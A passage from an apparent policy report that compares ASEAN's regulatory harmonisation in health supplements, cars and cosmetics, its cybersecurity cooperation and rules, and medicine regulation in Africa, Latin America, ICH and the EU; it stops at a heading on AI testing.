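**A ready external standard** looks close to necessary. The five sectors that ERIA scored all had one, and health supplements did not. Ng (2021), in *The ASEAN harmonization of technical standards on health supplements*, explains that these products are regulated by food authorities in some members and drug authorities in others, and that the two kinds of authority rely on different international texts. Experts from Thailand wanted a European test for health claims, under which the evidence is either sufficient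 or not. The group chose the tiered approach of the United States, Australia and New Zealand, but took from 2008 to 2017 to do so. A ready standard is not enough by itself. The car sector had one and still took a decade longer than planned, and Ing and colleagues say that the small local firms that make much of the region's prepared food often cannot comply with international standards or do not bother to.

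**Low risk** seems to affect how much control regulators will give up more than how quickly they agree. A regulator can let a lipstick onto the market without reviewing it first, then recall it if there is a problem, but few would do that with a heart drug. Even for low-risk products such as supplements, though, some regulators keep control. Many ASEAN members require supplements to be registered, which can take up to two years, while the EU and the United States require only notification.

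**Organised industry demand** doesn't explain the differences between sectors well, although accounts of cosmetics give it much of the credit. Nearly every industry wants common rules. *Integrated and Highly Contestable ASEAN* (Intal, Fukunaga and colleagues, 2014) reports that about four-fifths of businesses surveyed saw differing regulations and standards as serious barriers to trade within the region. How well industries were organised varied more, but didn't match the results. Electrical goods did well without a regional industry association, while carmakers had one and made less progress. The supplements industry had a seat in the regulators' working group and helped to pay for training, but the talks still ran for 17 years. Ng, who writes from the industry's side, nevertheless counts that partnership as a success. Cosmetics exporters probably differed because they wanted one particular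 text, which they already followed to sell in Europe.

**Laboratory capacity** explains differences between countries better than differences between sectors. Cambodia and Laos trail in almost every sector that requires testing. Cosmetics were affected least because a company can sell a cream before any government laboratory has tested it, whereas testing a car part takes expensive equipment from the start. Shared laboratories have eased the problem for electrical goods, and the arrangement on type approval could do the same for cars.

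**Protected domestic producers** held back harmonization most visibly in supplements. Members had agreed on a manufacturing standard when one country changed its representative. The new official reported that a national survey had found the country's small firms could not meet the standard. The working group asked the ASEAN secretariat whether a vote of nine to one would be enough to proceed, but the group reopened the discussion instead, and Ng says it took another two or three years to get all ten members to agree. The wider agreement was due for signature by the end of 2021, and ASEAN still does not list it as concluded. This is what Downs and colleagues would expect when a rule costs local firms business.

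Cars fit that account less well. Malaysia has long used industrial policy to build up its own carmakers, yet it adopted all 19 regulations and was the best prepared for the type-approval arrangement. Indonesia, another large assembler, also adopted all 19. Perhaps a government that wants to export cars gains from international safety rules and can protect its manufacturers in other ways. Some members, for instance, require up to 40 percent local content.

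Cosmetics and supplements are the most similar pair in the table. Both are fairly low-risk, had an organised industry, and have many small local producers. Thailand alone had more than 4,000 small cosmetics firms, and the Philippines said its small firms could not meet the cosmetics directive's manufacturing rules, but neither government blocked the directive. One reason may be that exporters and regulators had settled on the European text before small firms became the main concern. Another may be that the directive let governments postpone compliance costs. MBIE says it is unclear how far small firms that do not export comply. Where inspectors are scarce, a government can adopt a strict rule without forcing many of its own producers to change.

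## Has Southeast Asia aligned its cybersecurity requirements?

ASEAN's members have run joint cybersecurity drills since 2006, but they have hardly aligned their security rules for products and companies. ASEAN's reports count three kinds of work together: emergency teams that warn each other about attacks, norms on how governments should behave online, and technical requirements for products and services. Only aligning the technical requirements is harmonisation in the sense that applies to lamps and medicines, and members have made the least progress there.

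### A regional centre that Singapore pays for

A computer emergency response team (CERT) is a group of specialists who help when attackers break into a computer system. The ASEAN Regional CERT connects the members' national teams. In February 2023 the members agreed on how it would operate, and it opened in Singapore in October 2024, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (2024). A task force of members guides its work. Malaysia was the first to lead it, and The Star's *Asean emergency response team aims to counter regional threats* (2024) reported that the role passes to another member every two years.

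Singapore agreed to host the centre for up to ten years and to pay its full cost of US$10.1 million. This avoided ASEAN's usual rule of equal contributions and a standoff in which each country waits for a neighbour to pay. Earlier warnings and the benefits of hosting are presumably worth the cost of about $1 million a year to Singapore.

The centre has eight functions. It coordinates and shares information between national teams, keeps a list of expert contacts, hosts meetings and training, and runs exercises. It also works with foreign partners, companies and universities, helps national teams improve, and supports public awareness campaigns. None of these functions lets it demand information from a government, inspect a company or set a standard.

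National teams share threat information and technical advice through a central channel that began operating in May 2025. They first used it in an exercise that October, as CSA's *CERTS From ASEAN Member States Gather In Singapore For The First Time* (2025) describes. The 36 participants came from ten ASEAN countries, Timor-Leste and five partner countries, and the scenario involved attacks on gateways staff use to log in from home. The exercise is good evidence that the teams can work together, but weaker evidence that a government would promptly tell its neighbours about an embarrassing break-in at one of its ministries.

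The teams still lack some basic common tools. In its cybersecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030, ASEAN (2026) acknowledges that differing definitions and procedures can slow the response to an attack. It proposes a feasibility study on regional crisis response and suggests that members consider a template for reporting incidents to one another.

### Eleven norms and a checklist

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, for example, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyberattacks, and should respond when a country under attack asks for help. ASEAN's ministers subscribed to all 11 "in principle" in 2018, making ASEAN the first region to do so. ASEAN's previous strategy, for 2021 to 2025, envisaged a roadmap for carrying them out "at a comfortable pace" for all members.

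The *ASEAN Checklist for the Implementation of the Norms of Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (ASEAN, 2025) suggests steps that policymakers, response teams, engineers, lawyers and diplomats can take to implement each norm. ASEAN published it after several years of work with the UN. If an attack on Thailand came from computers in Malaysia, for example, Thailand would notify Malaysia. Malaysia would acknowledge the notice, without necessarily accepting the claim, and make every reasonable effort to help establish what had happened. But states "do not need to implement all steps" and can choose among them according to their priorities and resources.

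There is some evidence that members followed up nationally, but little of it shows that the norms caused a change. *Southeast Asia's Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists seven members that have published national cybersecurity strategies. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines published their first before ASEAN subscribed to the norms. By November 2025 only Singapore and Thailand had stated publicly how they think international law applies in cyberspace, although doing so takes little money and no laboratory.

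The norm against misuse of territory is a harder test. Criminal groups still run online scam centres in several Southeast Asian countries, and RSIS notes allegations that local officials ignore them for personal gain. Neighbouring countries bear much of the cost. In Singapore alone, scam victims lost more than S$385 million in the first half of 2024. Training can help police who do not know how to trace a scam, but it will not help much where officials profit from the scams. This fits Downs and colleagues' account better than Chayes and Chayes's, which emphasizes capacity.

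ASEAN has no shared procedure for deciding whether a member, or anyone else, has broken a norm. *After the Checklist* (Priyandita 2026) proposes starting with the technical side of attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. Willing members would pool their forensic skills, agree on a standard of evidence and begin with criminals, because accusing a state is much more sensitive. This order seems sensible. A common standard of evidence would show whether two teams with the same data reach the same answer, much as a round-robin test shows whether two laboratories get the same result for the same lamp. Ministers might still be unwilling to state the answer in public.

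### What counts as a completed standard?

In the checklist, members also set out much of what technical harmonisation would involve, but only as options. They could set minimum security standards for critical infrastructure such as power and water, certify products against international standards, recognise each other's certificates and create a regional certification framework.

ASEAN's figures suggest more progress than this. By June 2025, ASEAN counted 17 of the 19 initiatives in its 2021–2025 strategy as complete and the other two as partly complete. One was a framework for protecting critical infrastructure. As part of this work, the Philippines was still leading an inventory of how each member decides what is critical. The other was a set of security policies and guidelines for "smart cities", which use networked sensors and services.

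The completed initiatives include "regional cybersecurity standards for IoT" (the Internet of Things, meaning connected devices such as cameras, door locks and light bulbs). As evidence, ASEAN cites guidelines on connected devices and 5G networks, a white paper on standards for digital trade, and a workshop and a webinar with Japan in December 2024. These may all be useful, but a manufacturer could not use them to get a camera approved in Viet Nam. The new strategy proposes training in how to apply the standards and says members should "explore" how to work together on them.

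ASEAN's strategy for 2026 to 2030 is also cautious about common requirements. It commits only to a feasibility study for a cybersecurity baseline, which would set minimum protections for operators of critical infrastructure across the region. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), ministers agreed to "harmonise approaches" to the security of cloud services, which store data and run software on remote computers. Brunei is leading guidelines on how governments should adopt cloud services, and Malaysia is leading a framework for cloud computing across borders. Most of this work is still at step 1 (a shared vocabulary) on the five-step ladder of alignment.

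### One attack, four reporting rules

National laws have developed faster than regional ones. Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam all have rules to protect the computer systems behind essential services. ASEAN's 2026 strategy still listed the Philippines' bill as awaiting approval and the laws in Cambodia and Laos as drafts, and it had no entry for Myanmar or Timor-Leste.

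Deadlines for reporting an attack show how much the existing rules differ.

| Country | Main rules | First report of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Cybersecurity Act of 2018, amended in 2024 | Within 2 hours, under the 2018 regulations |
| Malaysia | Cyber Security Act 2024 | Immediately, with initial details within 6 hours |
| Indonesia | Presidential regulation of 2022 | Within 24 hours, under a 2024 rule from the national cyber agency |
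| Thailand | Cybersecurity Act 2019 | The act requires a report but sets no number of hours |

Suppose a payments company that all four governments treat as critical discovers at 9 a.m. that attackers have entered its network. It has to tell Singapore by 11 a.m., give Malaysia the first details by 3 p.m. and tell Indonesia by the next morning. Even if it reported to everyone within two hours, it would still have to work out whether the incident is serious enough to report in each country, whom to tell and what to include, all while its engineers are trying to stop the attack. According to the OECD, ASEAN has made common reporting standards a regional aim.

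The rules on cloud services differ in purpose as well as detail. Singapore's 2024 amendment extends its cybersecurity law to major providers of cloud services and data centres, so the government can require them to meet security standards. Indonesia's 2019 regulation on electronic systems generally requires public bodies to keep their data inside the country. A cloud company that meets Singapore's standards may therefore still have to build a data centre in Indonesia to serve public bodies there.

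Rules on reporting leaks of personal data are much more alike. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand all require companies to notify the authorities within about 72 hours, the limit in the European Union's data protection law. Members could copy that limit, much as they copied the EU's cosmetics rules, so ASEAN did not have to negotiate one. No foreign deadline for reporting attacks on critical infrastructure has had the same influence.

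### The telecom arrangement covers a different risk

The region's telecom regulators have a mutual recognition arrangement separate from the 2002 one on electrical goods. It follows a model from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a wider group of economies around the Pacific. In the first phase, regulators accept test reports from each other's recognised laboratories, and in the second, they accept certificates. Members choose when to take part in each phase.

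This arrangement could spare a router maker from repeating tests of the router's radio signals, electrical safety or ability to connect to a network. Those tests do not show whether a stranger can log in with the password "admin". A regulator could add security tests to the arrangement, but ASEAN's 2026 strategy does not mention it, even when discussing 5G and product certification. The strategy also gives no figures for how many test reports or certificates regulators accept, so there is little basis for judging how much exporters use the arrangement.

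### Singapore's label for connected devices

Singapore has gone furthest in setting security requirements for consumer products. In 2020 it launched the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which gives a device one to four asterisks. The Cyber Security Agency's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* describes the four levels, and a device must pass the lower levels before it can get a higher one.

1. **Basic protections.** The manufacturer avoids common mistakes such as shared default passwords, provides security updates and has a way to receive reports of flaws. These requirements come from EN 303 645, a standard from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI.
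2. **The international standard.** The device meets all the mandatory requirements of EN 303 645.
3. **Secure development and a software scan.** The manufacturer considers security throughout the design process, following a Singapore government guide. A laboratory also scans the device's software for known critical weaknesses and malicious code.
4. **Penetration testing.** A laboratory tries to break into the device using common methods of attack.

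The label is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which need at least level 1. Manufacturers had applied to label more than 1,000 products by March 2026.

Singapore has signed six recognition agreements, none of them with another ASEAN member. CSA's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* sets out the terms.

| Partner | Date | What Singapore recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2021, ended August 2025 | The Finnish label counted as level 3 |
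| Germany | 2022 | The German label counts as level 2 |
| Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group | March 2024 | The alliance's label for connected devices |
| South Korea | October 2024 | A certificate at "Basic" level or above counts as level 3 |
| United Kingdom | Before March 2026 | Meeting British law gives a simpler application for level 1 |
| Japan | March 2026, in effect from June | The basic Japanese label gives a simpler application for level 1 |

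Singapore's agreement with Germany brings the two countries close to step 5 for these products, because each accepts the other's label as proof that a device meets its own requirements. Under the agreement with Japan, a manufacturer with a Singapore label must still supply extra evidence on nine Japanese requirements. A manufacturer with a Japanese label must supply it on only one of Singapore's requirements, plus five more if the device is a home gateway.

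Manufacturers also cannot chain these agreements together. For example, a company that gets a Singapore label by showing a Korean certificate cannot then use that label to get a German one. The eleven ASEAN countries would need 55 agreements (11 × 10 ÷ 2) to recognise each other's labels in pairs. One regional arrangement could replace them all, which is a good reason to use a body like ASEAN.

Singapore is trying to build such an arrangement, but mostly outside the region. In October 2025 it launched the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative with ten partners. According to CSA's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative* (2025), the members intend "to consider" a common approach. Brunei is the only other ASEAN country in the initiative. Finland joined less than three months after closing its own labelling scheme.

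Singapore chose partners that already had a label, certificate or law it could compare with its own scheme, and that offer its manufacturers large or wealthy markets. A country without a scheme has nothing for Singapore to recognise in return, but it could still accept Singapore's label without a treaty. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar could do this to protect their consumers' routers without building a laboratory, much as they already rely on Singapore's certificates for electrical goods.

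### Why did cooperation come before common rules?

Cybersecurity resembles AI more than ASEAN's other product sectors do, because the technology changes quickly and people who understand the dangers often keep that knowledge secret. Rapid change and secrecy make it harder to agree on common rules, but they explain only part of the delay.

Speed is the weaker explanation. Attackers change their methods much faster than ASEAN can revise a standard, so a detailed list of defences could soon be out of date, but many basic protections last longer. In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai exploited weak default passwords to take over home routers and cameras, then used them to make much of the internet unreachable on the east coast of the United States. Devices with such passwords were still worth banning a decade later. ASEAN could also have endorsed an existing external standard, EN 303 645,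 as it endorsed external standards for electrical goods.

Secrecy probably matters more. A laboratory can safely publish the result of a lamp test, but details of a weakness in a power station could help an attacker. In CSA's *Chairman's Statement of the 10th ASEAN Ministerial Conference on Cybersecurity* (2025), ministers called cybersecurity a "key national security concern". Malaysia's deputy prime minister said that regional mechanisms must uphold "confidentiality, sovereignty and mutual trust", according to CYDES's *Malaysia leads Asean cybersecurity charge*. In a response network, each government decides each time what to share. A binding duty to report or to accept foreign certificates would remove some of that choice.

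But national security cannot explain why ASEAN has no common rule for smart light bulbs and baby monitors. Singapore has agreements with Germany and South Korea to recognize each other's consumer cybersecurity labels, and these do not give either country access to Singapore's critical infrastructure. Weak demand from manufacturers may be a better explanation. Exporters of electrical goods had a reason to want common rules because they had to repeat tests in different countries. A camera manufacturer has little reason to ask for a common security rule if most countries do not require a security test.

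As with cosmetics, common rules may be easier to introduce where there are no old ones to replace, so this may be a good time to act. If each member first creates its own labelling system, its officials and local laboratories may want to protect it.

### Is cooperation more useful anyway?

Perhaps ASEAN's cybersecurity work should be judged by its warnings and training rather than by common rules. A warning that reaches ten countries within an hour can stop an attack already under way, whereas a common standard might take ten years to negotiate. Warnings also help governments with very different laws, and the regional centre costs little. Training reaches countries that could not easily provide it alone. By mid-2025 a Japanese-supported centre in Thailand had trained 2,741 officials and Singapore's centre 2,033.

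This is a strong argument for building the response network first, but those figures only count people trained, so they don't show how many attacks the training helped stop. Better evidence would include how many warnings the national teams exchange, how quickly they arrive, and how many systems the recipients repair as a result. ASEAN's 2026 strategy gives none of these numbers. Its account of the 2021–2025 strategy mostly lists institutions, meetings, guidelines and courses.

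Cooperation also depends on the rules it supposedly replaces, because a national team cannot warn its neighbours about an attack that a hospital or power company never reported. If Singapore's operators must report within two hours while a neighbour's have no duty to report, Singapore will tend to share more information than it receives. A common minimum duty to report would make the regional centre more useful, even if members never agreed on anything else.

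Warnings and product rules also address different problems. A warning about a dangerous router flaw can reach a million households, but many of them will not read it, and some old devices may never receive a repair. A rule requiring updates and banning shared passwords would prevent some of those problems before the routers were sold. Fast cooperation probably helps more against attacks that nobody has seen before, while common requirements should help more with familiar mistakes in cheap devices.

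Governments have recently had to ask AI companies for the kind of information that a reporting rule would require. At a closed-door meeting in Singapore in October 2026, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report more quickly when attackers use AI systems, according to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) describes this as an effort by Singapore and several other countries. An ASEAN response team can pass on such a warning quickly, but only after a company decides to give it.

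## Do consensus bodies elsewhere do better, and what does enforcement add?

Southern Africa's drug regulators jointly assessed 333 applications in about eight years, while ASEAN's finished five in a similar time. Neither group can make a member act on the result, so a lack of enforcement cannot fully explain ASEAN's slow progress. Medicines are the best product for comparing regions because Africa, the Americas and Europe have all tried to align their approval processes, through regional bodies with very different powers over governments.

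### Southern Africa reviews hundreds of medicines together

The drug regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia launched ZaZiBoNa in October 2013 with help from WHO. They had large backlogs, kept losing trained staff and could not properly assess some types of product, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*. All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community later joined, but *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* (Sithole, Ngum and colleagues, 2024) reports that only nine were active members, able to assess applications and inspect factories.

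According to *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*, the bloc's 1999 health protocol, in force since 2004, commits its governments to help one another harmonise how they register medicines. Yet their regulators still worked in isolation nine years after it took effect. The treaty seems to have achieved less than a few memoranda between four agencies that each needed the help.

A company applies to each country where it wants to sell, with a minimum of two, and pays each country's fee. One regulator writes the first review and a second checks it. Assessors from all the active members then discuss the review and agree on a recommendation and a single list of questions. Each country separately sends the questions to the company and makes its own decision.

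*Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* reports 333 applications up to December 2021 and a median of 12 months to reach a recommendation. That is no faster than ASEAN's recent joint reviews, but quicker than some members' national procedures. ZaZiBoNa handled about 40 applications a year.

The comparison is a little unfair to ASEAN. ZaZiBoNa's assessors have common templates for generics, which need much shorter files than new drugs, while ASEAN at first accepted only medicines for priority diseases. ZaZiBoNa is also a small part of its members' work. *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe* reports that ZaZiBoNa accounted for 11 percent of Zimbabwe's new registrations in both 2017 and 2019, and 4 percent in 2018. Zimbabwe is a founding member, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

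### One African programme, three procedures

ZaZiBoNa belongs to the African Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiative, which began in 2009 and supports regional groups across the continent. Sithole and colleagues compared the three main groups.

| | East Africa | Southern Africa (ZaZiBoNa) | West Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2012 | 2013 | 2017, with joint reviews from 2019 |
| Who does the first review | Tanzania's regulator | One regulator, with a second to check | Assessors from seven countries, with a lead regulator that changes every two years |
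| When the company applies to each country | After the joint recommendation | Before the joint review | Up to two years after the joint review |
| Who decides | Each country | Each country | Each country |

East Africa's assessors first worked alongside WHO's in Copenhagen, but the region could not sustain this and moved the sessions home. West Africa's model is the most favorable to weak regulators because all 15 countries in the bloc can base their decisions on reviews by seven member countries.

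In 2021 and 2022 Sithole and colleagues surveyed and interviewed one official from each of the 23 participating agencies. The officials said the programme had strengthened regulators and made their requirements more similar. The most notable obstacle they identified was the lack of a binding legal framework for regional approvals.

Africa now has a continental body too, the African Medicines Agency in Kigali. It was established under a 2019 treaty and has been operational since October 2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). The treaty needed only 15 ratifications to take effect, so one slow government could not hold up the rest. By October 2026, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026).

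The agency is too young to have much of a record. It installed its technical committees in late October 2026 and opened two hubs the same week, one to coordinate regulators' training and one to help local manufacturers (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali*, 2026). Its director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, wants manufacturers to reach several markets without a separate process in each, but she leaves the legal gap open by ruling out replacing national regulators or removing sovereignty (The New Times, *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation*, 2026).

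### Why some professionals prefer to say "convergence"

*Regulatory convergence or harmonisation* (Essiam, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, compares how ASEAN and Latin America handle changes to the way a medicine already on sale is made. A company that moves production to another factory, for example, needs permission in every country where the drug is sold. ASEAN has a common guideline for such changes.

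For ASEAN, Essiam interviewed nine people who handle drug applications for companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and used eight of the interviews. For Latin America, 27 people took part, covering Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba and Mexico. Three of these participants had inside knowledge of a national regulator. None of the three ASEAN regulators gave usable answers, so the ASEAN findings come entirely from industry, which has an interest in fewer national requirements.

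The ASEAN interviewees disagreed about whether harmonisation had worked. Most described a common text that countries follow in their own way. Regulators sort the same product change into different categories, with different deadlines. In Malaysia, a new formulation can require a new product licence, while other countries would only update the existing one. One interviewee said in 2020 that Thailand's regulator was not confident using other countries' studies comparing generics with the original drugs, although Malaysia and Singapore accepted Thai studies. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that members were not fully applying ASEAN's 2017 arrangement on such studies.

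Three of the eight thought "convergence" described ASEAN better than "harmonisation". They took harmonisation to mean that every country applies the same requirements, and convergence to mean that countries move towards a common text at their own pace and keep some of their own requirements. One of them said that a region serious about harmonisation would have a timetable, and that "nobody talk about harmonization timetable".

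"Convergence" is probably the more accurate word, but it is also looser. A country that moves at all can claim to be converging, and without a date or a measure, nobody can say it has failed.

### Latin America has strong regulators that look elsewhere

The Pan American Network for Drug Regulatory Harmonization (PANDRH), which brings together regulators and industry from across the Americas, made the same change deliberately. Since a 2011 conference in Brazil, it has aimed at convergence rather than harmonization. It had written technical guidelines, but it has no legal authority, and national laws differed too much for countries to adopt one standard. PANDRH also replaced its working groups, some of which had gone on for years, with projects that have milestones and deliverables. None of Essiam's interviewees knew of a PANDRH project on manufacturing changes.

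A shortage of skill can't be the main reason. The Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office, gives its highest rating to all six regulators that Essiam studied. Yet one participant with inside knowledge said their agency inspected factories that the other top-rated agencies had already certified, and described a lack of trust between them. Another said their agency did not really look at its neighbours' rules and preferred to follow ICH, the international medicines council. All three insiders disagreed, one strongly, that their regulator would prefer to harmonise within the region, although one thought regional harmonisation would be beneficial.

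Interviewees also blamed political rivalry. Brazil and Argentina both belong to the trade bloc Mercosur, but neither accepts the other's medicine approvals. Small Caribbean states have gone further, with a regional system that one participant called fully harmonised. Like ZaZiBoNa's founders, they gain more from sharing assessors than Brazil would.

Essiam concluded that Latin America could learn from ASEAN's shared ambition to become an economic bloc. On this evidence, ASEAN is a fairly typical consensus body and may be one of the better ones.

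### How ICH gets members to follow guidelines that are not law

APEC asks even less of its 21 members. It writes no medicine rules of its own, but encourages regulators to adopt existing international guidelines at their own pace and to join the bodies behind them. *Measuring Progress of Regulatory Convergence and Cooperation Among Asia–Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)* reports that between 2008 and 2020 the number of its regulators in ICH rose from two to seven, and the number in PIC/S, the network of factory inspectorates, rose from four to 13. *Current GMP standards for the production of vaccines and antibodies* notes that PIC/S is itself non-binding. These are large increases for a voluntary programme, though some regulators would surely have joined anyway, since membership, particularly of ICH, is worth having.

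Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan founded ICH in 1990. It has issued about 70 guidelines, which do not bind anyone until a government puts them into law. The American regulator publishes them as guidance, which sets out its current thinking but has no legal force. ICH has no court. It tries to decide by consensus but can vote if consensus fails.

ICH influences regulators mainly through its conditions for membership. Since it opened up in 2015, regulators that want to join have had to meet the conditions that Lindström-Gommers (2016) set out in *ICH Reform* while chairing the ICH assembly.

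- It has attended at least three meetings in the previous two years.
- It has sent experts to the groups that write guidelines.
- It has already implemented three guidelines: Q1 on how long a medicine keeps, Q7 on making active ingredients and E6 on running clinical trials.

In return, it gets a vote and a place in the drafting groups. Observers may attend the assembly but cannot vote and have no duties.

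This reverses the usual burden of proof, in which a neighbour has to be willing to complain and a court has to establish that an unwilling government has broken a rule. ICH can wait for the applicant to show that it has complied. This is close to the selective membership that Downs and colleagues suggested.

Regulators could also help their own countries' exporters by joining ICH. International buyers of medicines used WHO's label of "stringent regulatory authority" as a sign of quality. Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reported that WHO linked this label to ICH membership until ICH's expansion led it to propose a new definition.

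Members that want a seat on ICH's management committee must have implemented more of its guidelines. To check this, ICH commissions a survey that asks companies whether they agree with regulators' claims, and they mostly do. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that implementation of five second-tier guidelines rose from 47 percent in 2019 to 73 percent in 2024. Some of that increase may be due to changes in membership. Britain's regulator, for instance, joined in its own right in 2022 after years of following ICH guidelines as part of the EU.

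Nigeria and South Africa are better evidence that the entry conditions work. Both were still observers in the 2024 survey but had implemented the entry guidelines on stability and clinical trials. RQA, an association of research quality professionals, reported that they became members in November 2025. By June 2026 ICH had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026).

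ICH also makes an agreed text hard to change. FDA's *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024) allows staff only minor editorial changes at that stage, because larger ones would need every ICH party's approval. ASEAN's members, by contrast, agree on a guideline and then write national versions.

### What the club cannot do

ICH has less power over regulators after they join. Lindström-Gommers calls implementation an "expectation" of members, and Essiam's interviewees doubted that Brazil, a member, would drop requirements that go beyond ICH's. But one of them said Brazil's regulator had become more willing to listen to companies' objections, because both sides could base their arguments on ICH texts. ICH published a revised Q1 on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026). Members that qualified under the old version now have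 to decide how quickly to adopt the new one.

ICH guidelines also cover the evidence regulators ask for and leave the decision to each regulator. ICH's 2023 guideline on tracking where a gene therapy travels in the body spared companies many country-specific animal studies. Yet *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* finds that American, European and Japanese regulators still differ substantially on manufacturing data, clinical evidence and early access.

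Even rich regulators find it hard to rely on each other's work. Several of them share inspections of factories that make active pharmaceutical ingredients. They readily exchange inspection plans, but RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort* describes only moderate progress on exchanging inspection reports, and joint inspections fell by half between two reporting periods. These agencies have money and trained inspectors, so a lack of resources can't be the reason.

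### What the European Union can compel

The European Union differs from all these bodies because its members have accepted laws that override their own. This affects product safety in three ways.

EU law sets broad safety requirements, and European standards bodies write the technical detail in harmonised standards. For lamps, they turned CISPR 15 into a European standard, EN 55015. Every national standards body had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Once the European Commission lists a harmonised standard in the EU's official journal, regulators must presume that a product built to it meets the requirements it covers. ASEAN's 2005 electrical treaty has much the same design but allows different editions of a standard.

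If a government breaks EU law, the Commission can open infringement proceedings by sending a formal letter and then a reasoned opinion. If that fails, it can take the government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine a country that ignores a judgment. A shut-out lamp-maker can rely on EU law in the courts of the country that refused its goods, without waiting for the Commission to act.

**Approval of medicines.** A company can send one application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and the European Commission's decision then applies in all 27 member states. For many other medicines, one country leads the assessment and the others must recognise it unless they see a potential serious risk to public health. If the countries cannot agree, EMA's experts review the dispute and the Commission makes a binding decision. Sithole and colleagues note that the African programmes have no equivalent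 of either route. *A Proposed Global Medicines Agency (GMA) to Make Biological Drugs Accessible* points out that some additional national requirements still remain in Europe, such as translations and label changes.

The European Commission often has to use its enforcement powers. In the years around 2020 it opened roughly 500 to 900 infringement cases a year across all areas of law, or about 20 to 30 for each member state. Many were against governments that had missed a deadline for writing an EU directive into national law. Most cases end before the court rules, so fines are rare. But the number of cases suggests that even fairly rich governments with capable ministries fall behind unless someone presses them to comply, so a lack of capacity may not be the only reason for ASEAN's delays.

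Europe's history is a better guide to what binding decisions add. From the 1970s, a committee of national regulators gave opinions on medicines companies wanted to sell in several countries, but governments could ignore those opinions. Regulators objected to nearly every application. In 1995, a new system made the outcome binding. EMA now recommends around 100 medicines a year for EU-wide approval.

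Binding law is only part of the reason for this, because the same reform also created EMA, which today has about 900 staff and a budget of several hundred million euros, most of it from companies' fees. ASEAN's medicines working group has nothing comparable. But the earlier European committee drew on much the same national experts from much the same rich countries, and they had not managed to accept one another's judgement voluntarily.

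### European rules spread without European courts

The EU also influences countries that its courts cannot reach. A factory in India or Viet Nam that exports medicines to Europe has to meet Europe's manufacturing rules, and it is often cheaper to run the whole factory by those rules than to keep two systems. Once a country's exporters comply, its regulator has less reason to require something different. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

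Some of ASEAN's own rules came from the EU this way. ASEAN's listed inspectorates must meet the standard of PIC/S, whose manufacturing guide is almost identical to the EU's. One of Essiam's interviewees believed that ASEAN's first guidelines followed Singapore's, which mostly mirrored the EU's. ASEAN's cosmetics rules also came from the EU.

Market access works well on exporters but has little effect on factories that sell only at home. Two of Essiam's ASEAN interviewees said that regulators have to consider local manufacturers who could not meet international requirements, and governments sometimes ask less of them. Market access also spreads requirements without building trust between regulators, so a regulator that copies Europe's rules in full may still repeat its neighbour's review of the same drug.

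### How much of the gap is enforcement?

ASEAN's lack of enforcement power has little to do with why it has done so few joint reviews. Southern Africa had no more enforcement power but did far more reviews, because its regulators had backlogs they could not clear alone. Singapore and Malaysia are under less pressure, and the members that need help most have few assessors to contribute. Money and staff would probably increase the number of ASEAN reviews quickly, as would opening the procedure to more ordinary generics.

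The evidence is mixed on whether preventing different national versions of a shared text requires enforcement. ICH keeps its members fairly close to its guidelines without a court, so enforcement is not strictly necessary. But ICH can make countries meet conditions before they join, and membership is attractive because it includes the regulators of the world's richest drug markets. ASEAN's members already belonged when they started to harmonise, and their combined market is less attractive. ASEAN could still set entry conditions for particular schemes, as it already does for laboratories and inspectorates.

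Enforcement seems to matter most in getting one country to accept another's approval. Of the bodies compared here, only the EU has achieved this across many countries with large drug industries of their own. The United States and Europe have money, expertise and decades of cooperation through ICH, but each still makes its own decision on every new drug. Latin America's top-rated regulators do the same.

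Neither law nor staff can remove the limit set by market size, as with Roche's antibody in Cambodia and Laos. Even in the EU, companies often launch approved medicines late, or not at all, in smaller and poorer member states.

If ASEAN received EMA's budget but no new legal powers, it could probably review dozens of medicines a year, though a company would still need a separate approval from every member. With EMA's legal powers and no new money, one approval could cover the region, but the queue would be very long.

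## What has Southeast Asia set up for testing AI systems?

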